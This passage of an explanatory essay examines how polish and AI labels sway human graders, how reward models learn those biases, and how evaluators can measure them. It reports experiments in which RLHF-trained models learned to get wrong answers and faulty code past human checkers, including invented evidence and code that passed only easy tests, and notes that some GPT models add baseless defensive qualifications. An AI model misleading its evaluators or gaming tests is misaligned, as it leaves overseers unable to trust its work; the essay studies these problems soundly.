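People slightly preferred the AI's text in every task when they saw no labels, but lost that preference when they saw correct ones. Zhu and colleagues report a preference of "over 30%" for human labels, which is a relative increase. In the Wikipedia task, for example, the share choosing the human text rose by about a third, from 48.8 percent without labels to 64.8 percent with correct ones.

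The swing was much larger for the crowd workers than for Haverals and Martin's participants. The crowd workers may have seen less difference in quality between the texts and so relied more on the labels. They also earned only 42 to 60 cents a task, and a worker in a hurry could choose by the labels alone. Haverals and Martin's participants may have taken the same shortcut to some extent, since they spent about 90 seconds on a choice with labels and about 116 seconds without them.

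Queneau's reputation may account for part of the 13.7 points, because the human label gave his name. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with plain labels, and even when they credited "an award-winning AI", but they tested these labels only on the language models. The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. With correct labels, the models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the book's Cockney version, but with swapped labels they called it caricatured or nearly incomprehensible.

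Ratings show the size of an AI label's effect better than a choice between two texts, because even a slight dislike of the label can decide a close choice. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped a person write it. The average drop was 6.2 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

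The researchers link this drop to AI writing seeming less authentic. *Know Your Author* (2026) sets out another possible reason, which is that people judge quality partly by effort and assume that AI text took seconds to produce. That would be the reverse of trusting a polished memo because it looks like it took hours.

### Editing a draft with a label on it

People who are suspicious of AI writing would probably change more of it when they have to revise a draft themselves. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Sanchaita Hazra and colleagues had 297 editors revise three abstracts each, and told some of them whether a human or an AI had written each one. Editors who weren't told changed less in the AI-written abstracts than in the human-written ones. Each editor could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of their three abstracts, picked at random. The reviewers never learned the source.

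Editors changed an average of 248 characters in abstracts labeled as human-written and 310 in human abstracts without a label. In AI abstracts, they changed 211 characters with the label and 245 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI label therefore didn't make editors more critical.

Hazra and colleagues suggest that disclosure works as a social signal, and that people hold back from correcting a human author. The evidence for this is thin. The result for human abstracts only just reached statistical significance, and a drop of 62 characters under one label and 35 under the other doesn't show that the labels had different effects. Most of the editors were students, and unlike the rest, those with doctorates changed more in unlabelled AI abstracts than in unlabelled human ones.

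Making fewer changes didn't seem to hurt. Reviewers accepted 77 percent of the AI abstracts when the editor had known the source and 71 percent when the editor hadn't, though this difference too could be chance.

### Screeners who had to guess

Graders can also suspect AI use when nobody labels the work. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) studied 697 applications for a teaching fellowship in Ghana. Staff and former fellows marked six short essays in each application from one to five, and GPT-4 marked them separately. A detection tool classified about 45 percent of the essays as AI-written, but the human graders didn't see its results, and the marking criteria didn't mention AI use.

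In the study by Awuah and colleagues, screeners gave AI-written essays marks about 10 percent higher than the others, while GPT-4 gave them marks about 13 percent higher. The paper reports that the screeners discounted AI-written essays, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. The extra marks the screeners gave fell by about half as they read more applications and apparently learned to recognise AI writing.

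The applicants had chosen whether to use AI, so the essays differed in more than their source. The AI-written essays were about 40 words longer and much less likely to include specific details, such as the applicant's university. The premium may have shrunk because screeners came to dislike AI use, or because they grew tired of generic answers.

The experiment also tested whether people defer to a machine's judgment. For some applications, the screeners gave a mark, then saw GPT-4's mark and could revise their own. When the two disagreed, the screeners' final mark still differed from GPT-4's in 80.6 percent of cases. Sticking to their own marks led to worse selections. Applicants were 84 percent more likely to get a job offer when GPT-4's marks alone decided who went to interview than when the screeners' marks did. This was partly because GPT-4 sent more people to interview, but its 50 highest-ranked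 applicants were also about 55 percent more likely to get an offer than the screeners' top 50. Showing GPT-4's marks to the screeners brought no clear improvement.

The screeners revised their mark in 62 percent of the cases in which GPT-4 was stricter than they were, but in only 23 percent of those in which it was more generous. The Greek teachers also seemed to give an AI's verdict extra weight only when it was harsh. Graders may take a low mark as a hint that they have missed something. That would have been reasonable in Ghana, because GPT-4 usually marked more generously than the screeners, so a low mark from it was unusual.

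### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person, and "algorithm appreciation" to mean a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) recounts Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises work by Logg, Minson and Moore, who found that people favoured algorithms when estimating something in a picture, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. Researchers who study decision-making had predicted aversion in the romantic case. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. That may help explain why the screeners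 in Ghana overrode GPT-4 so often, since they had already committed to a mark, whereas the Greek teachers saw the suggested mark first.

On average, people are slightly averse to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the kind of AI and its purpose. MIT Sloan reports that another analysis covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote that analysis, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people appreciate AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment.

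This theory fits the label penalty on creative writing, where many readers presumably doubt that AI is more capable, but it doesn't fit the Greek teachers. They rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and three in four of the reservations in their written comments concerned its failure to consider a pupil's circumstances. According to the theory, both views should have made them resist its marks. However, the theory concerns what people prefer, and people can rely on a judgement they rate poorly when accepting it saves effort. The students in the flight simulation likewise relied on an aid they underrated.

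### How the effects can add up

The formula for a mark has one term for polish and another, c, for the belief that a machine did the work. Deference to a machine's verdict comes in as a separate step:

final mark = own mark + w × (machine's mark − own mark)

Here w is the weight that the grader gives to the verdict, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she copies it.

Suppose the logistics expert would have given the fluent warehouse memo 6.4, a point more than the rubric justified, but then learns that a model wrote it. If she takes off 6.2 percent, the average penalty in the creative writing experiments, her mark falls to 6.0. Then she sees that an automated grader gave the memo 8. With w at 0.3, her final mark is 6.0 + 0.3 × 2.0, or 6.6, which is still 1.2 more than the rubric justified, despite the penalty.

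These seemingly contradictory effects can therefore coexist. None of these experiments measured all three in the same graders, so the sizes in the example are illustrative. The effects may also depend on one another. For instance, a grader who distrusts AI writing might give less weight to an automated grader, which would make the final mark lower than this sum suggests.

### Exceptions

Labels seem to matter less when graders can check the work against a clear rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt at it used the letter nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose this attempt as the better match when it was correctly labeled as AI work, but only 6 of 33 did when it was falsely labeled as human, the reverse of the usual pattern. The numbers are too small to show that the human label hurt, but they give no sign that it helped. The language models were easier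 to mislead, choosing the faulty text in 11 of 38 runs with the correct label and 23 of 36 with the false one.

The penalty can also disappear when people don't expect a mixture of human and AI work. Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles labeled as the work of either a person or AI. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing both human and AI profiles. A teacher who suspects some pupils of using a chatbot will probably apply the penalty, but an evaluator who knows that two models produced every report in a batch may not.

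The same paper describes a side effect of labelling only some items. When some posts carry a credibility warning, people find posts without one more believable. If AI labels work the same way, a journal that flags the AI-written manuscripts it detects could make referees more trusting of those it misses.

Low marks don't always lead people to treat the work differently. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. Those told it was by AI rated it lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more. A manager could likewise mark down an AI-written report and then act on it as readily as if a colleague had written it.

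### When "automation bias" is the right name

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used "automation bias" to mean errors people make when they rely on automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more loosely as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which could cover almost any case where an AI-written report gets too high a mark. The older definition is more useful for grading because it names a cause. An experimenter can test for that cause by telling some graders that a person was responsible for the report and seeing whether they check it more.

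By that standard, a programmer who merges faulty code without reading it because the model is usually right shows automation bias. The Greek teachers are a reasonable example when the suggested mark was too harsh, since they corrected less of the error when they thought the mark came from an AI. That bias left marks too low, so automation bias doesn't always make graders lenient.

"Automation bias" is the wrong term for leniency in graders who don't know that a machine was involved. Atlassian's reviewers, for example, believed that a colleague had written the polished proposal. Screeners in Ghana gave AI-written essays the largest premium early on, when they were worst at recognising them, and the premium shrank as they got better at it. If trust in machines had caused the premium, it should have grown.

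Using the wrong name can also lead to the wrong remedy. A manager who blames automation bias for lenient marks might tell graders which reports came from AI, expecting them to check those more carefully. The experiments with labels suggest that marks would fall, but a grader can take points off a report without finding anything wrong with it. The logistics expert could lower the memo's mark from 6.4 to 6.0 and still not notice the missing lease penalty.

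## What happens when models are trained on such marks?

If the logistics expert overrates one fluent memo, the harm may be limited to one retailer. But developers also train language models on people's marks. A model trained on marks from graders who overvalue polish will produce more polished work, whether or not its analysis improves.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people reading two answers to the same request and choosing the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. They use the reward model instead of people at this stage because training produces far more answers than anyone could read.

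Most reward models assume that the scores relate to people's choices like this:

chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Wu and Aji's Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

A reward model trained on graders' choices between two answers learns only from the difference between their scores, so anything that affects both scores equally cancels out. A harsh grader is harsh on both answers, and if she knows that a machine wrote both, any effect of that knowledge cancels too. Polish cancels only when both answers are equally polished. Otherwise, the reward model learns to give polish roughly the weight that the graders gave it, and their choices don't show whether that weight was deserved.

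### How selection magnifies a small bias

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a language model writes 16 drafts of the warehouse memo and the reward model scores them as follows:

reward = substance + 0.5 × polish

Say the retailer cares only about substance, so the 0.5 is pure bias. Substance and polish vary independently between drafts, each following a bell curve. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which gives:

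gain in substance = 1.77 × variance of substance / standard deviation of reward

gain in polish = 1.77 × 0.5 × variance of polish / standard deviation of reward

If substance and polish both have a standard deviation of 1, the reward's standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. The chosen draft is then about 1.58 points better than average in substance and 0.79 points better in polish, so the reward is still useful despite its bias.

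Now suppose the model makes much the same mistakes in every draft, so that substance has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The chosen draft gains about 0.13 in substance and 1.64 in polish. The reward model is no more biased than before, but the drafts differ little in substance. If all 16 omit the lease penalty, the chosen draft will omit it too.

Training has a similar effect, except that it changes what the model tends to write in future. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

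new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. In the example with little variation in substance, training raises average substance by 0.04/β and average polish by 0.5/β. Polish gains 12.5 times as much, the same ratio as in choosing the best of 16. A weaker penalty increases both gains but doesn't change the ratio. The calculation is idealised because, past some point, extra formatting makes a real memo worse.

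### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two small models from 2023. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs, which the researchers could check with an average of 34 tests per problem.

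For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

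Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether the output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The output's correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but the evaluators approved more of it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Graders' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that graders approved, before and after |
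|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, graders ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They hadn't become lazier, since the readers used the full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

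After training, the question-answering model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Training therefore favoured whatever got past the check, even when the work was less polished.

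Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding true correctness, meaning the right answer or a program that passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Graders' tendency to approve wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Since the training method was otherwise the same, this suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

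However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They describe their counter-evidence as not comprehensive in an online post on the same work, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, and they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The results in the table are therefore better evidence that a model can learn to get mistakes past careful graders than that ordinary RLHF teaches it to.

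Another experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), had a similar result. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers got the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for example, weasel words rose by about 9.8 percent and empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent. The answers may also have become more helpful, so some of the increase in ratings may have been deserved.

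### What reward models score highly

Researchers can also test a reward model directly by giving it two versions of an answer that differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier on jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, it compared four reward models' choices on 100 pairs of answers with the majority view of three people.

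The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4 percent of the pairs overall, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. They differed on only about 15 percent of the pairs that tested lists, because people favored lists almost as much as the reward models did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. When only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model can apparently turn a slight preference in its data into a much stronger one. One plausible reason is that jargon in real answers often comes with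 expert content, so the training data don't show which of the two people were choosing.

This method treats the majority's choice as correct, so it can't detect a bias that people and reward models share. If people choose lists because they look organised, a reward model that also favours lists will appear perfectly accurate.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. All five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the same words to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Hosking's crowd workers also trusted assertive answers too much, but Fein and colleagues didn't trace the reward models' preference to human graders.

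The results for length were less uniform. An older reward model favoured long answers to maths problems. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the right one was long. The assumption that reward models always favour length is therefore out of date.

### Fixing one bias can feed another

In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. But disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists, where the models had already been close to people's preferences, and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery.

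The ideal correction for length bias is also unclear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length, but cautions that people often want thorough answers with supporting evidence, which tend to be longer. A reward model that ignored length completely might therefore reflect readers' needs less accurately.

Newer methods cover more features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test using pairs of answers in which people rejected the longer one, which was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. The test would expose a reward model that always favours long answers, but not one that always favours short answers, which would get a perfect score.

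When developers correct only one feature, they can make a model worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward model that took off points for length. At the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

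They argue that the penalty shifted the training towards confidence, since hedging adds words and reward models tend to score it lower. But confidence rose only slightly, while accuracy fell sharply. Shorter answers may also have given the model less room to work out the answer. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have counted the penalty as a success.

Most published checks have a related weakness, because they test the reward model on a fixed set of answers, not on what a language model writes after training with it. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined one published correction for length on five reward models. Across a whole set of questions, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones. The second result matters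 more, because in training a model's answer competes with other possible answers to the same question. None of 30 published studies of such corrections reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias without creating another.

### Tests, proofs and rubrics

Some rewards are based on a program's checks instead of a person's impression. The program can run tests on code, compare a final answer with a known solution, or check a formal proof step by step. Formatting and tone then don't affect the reward. In the example with 16 drafts, removing polish from the reward would raise the gain in substance from 0.13 to 0.35, even with a standard deviation in substance of 0.2, and the chosen draft would on average be no more polished than the rest.

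The model can still exploit whatever the check leaves out. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to write programs that passed two easy tests. One program passed every test a student tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set. Using the full set as the reward made the programs more correct. But a larger set of tests can also have gaps, and code can pass every test and still be hard for a colleague to maintain.

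Rewarding the final answer also leaves the explanation unchecked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers to the reading questions, the accompanying arguments were generally unconvincing, and graders often said they were unsure. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement matches the original question. A prose summary could still exaggerate the result.

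Nobody can run a test on most of the warehouse memo, so a developer might use a rubric instead. Polish can do little to influence the answer to "Does the memo include the cost of ending the lease early?", but it can easily influence the answer to "Is the analysis thorough?", which a person or an automated grader still has to judge. If the rubric's writer also overlooked the cost of ending the lease, a memo that omits it won't lose any reward.

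Lamparth and colleagues' theory covers rewards from rubrics and tests as well as from learned reward models, so correcting one flaw in a rubric could also push a model towards exploiting another. Their experiments used only learned reward models, so they don't show how often this happens with rubrics or tests.

### Where the AI style comes from

Readers often recognise a chatbot's smooth phrasing and regular structure, which graders may have encouraged by rewarding them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Both versions continued the same openings from essays, news articles and other human texts, at similar lengths. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2 percent of the texts written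 by models before post-training and 98.5 percent of those written after it.

The two versions received their instructions in different formats, which explains part of the gap. When the researchers gave three pairs of models identical prompts, post-training still raised the detection rate by 31 to 90 percentage points. So post-training changes the style, but preference training is only one part of post-training.

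Anand and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activity that they could remove while a model was writing. Removing it reduced Pangram's detection rate by more than 70 points for seven of 11 models. In models they could examine at several stages of post-training, the pattern was generally strongest after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, which usually comes later, added to the pattern for some kinds of text, such as news.

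This is evidence that graders aren't responsible for the whole style. They may still be partly responsible, because developers may have chosen the example answers for their polish or taken them from models that had already learned from human preferences. The researchers say they can't tell whether the examples or the preferences are responsible. Finding out would take an experiment that starts from the same model and varies the two separately.

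Recent GPT models instead tend to add qualifications that have no basis in the text they are revising. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT models from GPT-5.5 onwards added clearly more of these baseless qualifications than the authors had. GPT-6 Astra added the most and also retracted 7.9 percent of the authors' claims. In one case, it wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's readability scores supported the original claim.

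Such retractions were usually justified. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers, in rewrites where the prompt had asked it to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Both considered 13 of these warranted and only one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 from three models' rewrites, and both judged 36 of them redundant.

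AI reviewers rewarded the qualifications anyway. Removing only the qualifying phrases lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of ten. Four human readers rated GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions 5.05 out of seven for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for its polished ones. A model trained on scores like the AI reviewers' would probably learn to write defensively.

Liao and colleagues don't show that this is what happened, and they say they can't tell which part of training is responsible. The models added no such qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph, so the habit depends on the task. Claude and DeepSeek models added very few when asked to prepare paragraphs for review, so the habit doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of modern training. It also conflicts with the reward models' preference for confident answers to factual questions, so a general bias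 towards assertiveness can't explain both.

### What readers gain from polished models

Training towards clear writing can make a model much more useful. In Anand and colleagues' study, an automated grader rated the post-trained models' texts above the earlier models' in 94 percent of comparisons for fluency and 97 percent for relevance, counting ties as half. An automated grader may favour the AI style, but in a small check, human evaluators also rated the post-trained texts higher, by 0.86 points for fluency and one point for relevance on five-point scales.

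In the human check, texts altered to remove the AI-like pattern were just as relevant as the ordinary post-trained ones but scored half a point lower for fluency. Some became plainer without losing anything important, but others lost useful detail, and the worst example became ungrammatical. A developer who trained away everything graders like about polished prose would probably make the model's writing harder to follow.

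## How can an evaluation tell whether polish is swaying its graders?

An evaluator can't tell from marks alone whether a developer's graders overvalue polish, because a polished report with a high mark may deserve it. An evaluator who can still choose what the graders see should have them grade rough and polished versions of the same work, or plant errors and count how many they find. An evaluator who already has thousands of votes or marks has to adjust for polish statistically, which requires more assumptions.

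### Varying polish and correctness together

A factorial test varies two or more things in every combination. For each item, the evaluator prepares a correct version and a flawed one, then makes a rough and a polished copy of each. Each grader should receive only one of these four versions, chosen at random, because anyone who reads two will notice what changed. With four groups of graders and at least four items, each group can mark every item once and still see all four kinds of version.

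Suppose the logistics expert and her colleagues mark many such memos, and their marks average out like this:

| | Rough | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease penalty included | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| Lease penalty left out | 4.9 | 6.4 | +1.5 |

Polish raises scores by 1.1 points on average. Under the rubric, better presentation justifies only 0.5 of those points, so the other 0.6 is leniency towards polish.

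The test also gives the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (flawed polished − flawed rough) − (correct polished − correct rough)

Here the interaction is 1.5 − 0.7, or 0.8. Graders took off 1.8 points for the missing penalty in a rough memo but only 1.0 in a polished one. A general preference for good writing would have raised the marks of correct and flawed memos equally, so the interaction suggests that graders missed or forgave the fault more often when the memo was polished. An interaction can also appear when graders catch every fault, if correct memos already get nines out of ten and polish has little room to raise them. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing items that score in the middle of the scale.

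Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many marks, because the interaction is a difference between two differences. If the marks for each kind of memo have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 400 marks give a margin of error of about 0.3 for the average effect and 0.6 for the interaction. The true margins are wider, since marks from the same grader or on the same item tend to be alike. Adding graders can't make up for having few items. A thousand people marking one memo will show only how polish affects the marks for that memo, whose fault may be unusually easy to overlook.

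The test works only if polishing leaves the content unchanged, but a language model asked to improve a text often changes more than its style. Hosking's assertive and cautious answers, for example, contained different numbers of factual errors. A model might also correct the planted error without mentioning it, or add a helpful sentence about leases. So the evaluator should list every claim, figure, source and qualification in the rough version and check each against the polished one, then repeat the process in reverse to catch additions. Ideally, two people who don't know the purpose of the test do this separately.

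Evaluators can also reduce both versions to bare lists of claims and have specialists mark the lists for substance. If the list from the polished version gets higher marks, the polishing changed the content. Other readers should confirm that the polished version reads better, because otherwise a finding of no effect might only mean that the polishing failed.

Confident tone is the hardest feature to vary without changing the content. Changing "will probably save money" to "will save money" makes a memo sound more confident, but it also makes a stronger claim, which may be false. An evaluator can change only phrases that don't affect the claims, but this tests a milder form of confidence. Length is a similar problem if the polished version is longer. Wu and Aji addressed this by producing each kind of answer at two lengths.

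A factorial test takes a lot of work for long reports, since somebody has to prepare and check four versions of each. Its results also apply only to the kinds of polish and error the evaluator chose. Errors that an experimenter inserts may be easier to find than the ones a model makes itself, which usually fit the surrounding argument.

### Planted errors and false alarms

A mark of 6.4 doesn't show whether the expert noticed the missing penalty. The evaluator can find out more by mixing reports that contain planted errors with sound ones and asking graders which are flawed. The evaluator can then calculate the hit rate, which is the share of flawed reports that graders flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound reports they flag.

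Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and radar blips, turns these rates into separate measures of sensitivity and criterion:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A grader who guesses has a d′ of 0. The value of c is positive for a grader who is reluctant to call anything flawed and negative for one who readily calls things flawed.

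In this invented example, the same graders check rough and polished reports:

| | Flawed reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Polished | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 0.70 |

For the rough reports, z(hits) is 0.524 and z(false alarms) is −0.842. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.37. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing its sign gives a c of 0.16.

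The graders are more lenient with the polished reports, but they can still tell flawed from sound about as well as they can with the rough ones. They miss 50 percent of the flawed polished reports, compared with 30 percent of the flawed rough ones, but they also wrongly flag far fewer of the sound polished reports. If they had flagged 50 percent of the flawed polished reports and still 20 percent of the sound ones, d′ would have dropped to 0.84, which would mean that polish made the faults harder to see.

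An evaluator who tested only flawed reports couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the hit rate would be 50 percent in each. Atlassian's experiment has this limitation because all three versions of its help-desk proposal contained both flaws.

A higher criterion can be the right one. If missing a fault is as bad as raising a false alarm, the best criterion is the one that produces the fewest mistakes. For graders with a d′ of 1.41, that is a c of 0.70 when about 27 percent of the polished reports are flawed, and a c of 0 when half are. Graders may come to the experiment with a criterion that suits their ordinary work, where polished reports might have fewer faults. The evaluator should therefore make faults about as common as they are in real work, or tell the graders how common they are in the experiment.

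An unchanged d′ also may not mean that polish left the graders' sensitivity intact. With 100 reports of each kind, the rise in c of 0.54 would have a margin of error of about 0.29, so the graders have clearly become more lenient. But the difference in d′ would be 0.04, plus or minus 0.58, so polish could have substantially reduced their sensitivity without the experiment detecting it.

The formulas also fail if graders flag every flawed report or none of the sound ones, because z is then infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count. The formulas assume that sound and flawed reports vary equally in how suspicious they look. If they don't, a change in criterion can look like a change in sensitivity. Evaluators can test this assumption by asking graders how confident they are, instead of only asking for a yes or no.

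Some evaluations already plant crude faults. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a site where people compared pairs of models' answers, and slipped in checks in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. This suggests they were paying attention, but an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a missing lease penalty. Using plausible factual errors in some of the checks, and varying the polish of the answers, would give the site a running estimate of both measures.

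### Adjusting votes for style

Public leaderboards rank models by letting visitors ask anything they like, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Nobody has made matching versions of these answers, so the operators use style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. It adds a term to the usual formula for pairwise votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + β · (xA − xB))

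Here θ is a model's strength, x measures the style of its answer, and β is the weight of style in the votes. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that turns scores into choices in a reward model.

Suppose model A beats model B 65 percent of the time, β is 0.6, and A's answers exceed B's by 0.7 on the measure of style. A win rate of 65 percent corresponds to 0.62 inside the brackets. Style accounts for 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, which leaves 0.20 for the difference in strength. If both models' answers had the same style, A would win about 55 percent of the time, and its lead on the Elo scale would shrink from about 108 points to about 35.

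β can be estimated because a model's style varies between answers. A and B may be compared hundreds of times, and sometimes B's answer is longer. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, β is positive. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the votes between them couldn't show whether people liked A for its length or for something else.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) introduced the adjustment to the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. The adjustment accounts for each answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

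Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, which came second. In an otherwise even contest, a model whose response was one standard deviation longer than its opponent's would win 56 percent of the time. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

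The site has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. Its ranking code is public, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes, so outsiders can rerun the analysis with other features.

The operators have changed the adjustment several times. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 they made unadjusted scores the default again for answers based on web searches, where style seemed to affect votes differently. In May 2026 they began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. They noticed that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so they added a term for each bias to the same formula. The method used to control for style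 can therefore also remove the effect of anything else measurable that affects votes and shouldn't.

### How far the rankings move

Some of the largest recent shifts are on Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena and applies style control by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, recorded these ranks on 27 July 2026:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
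|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

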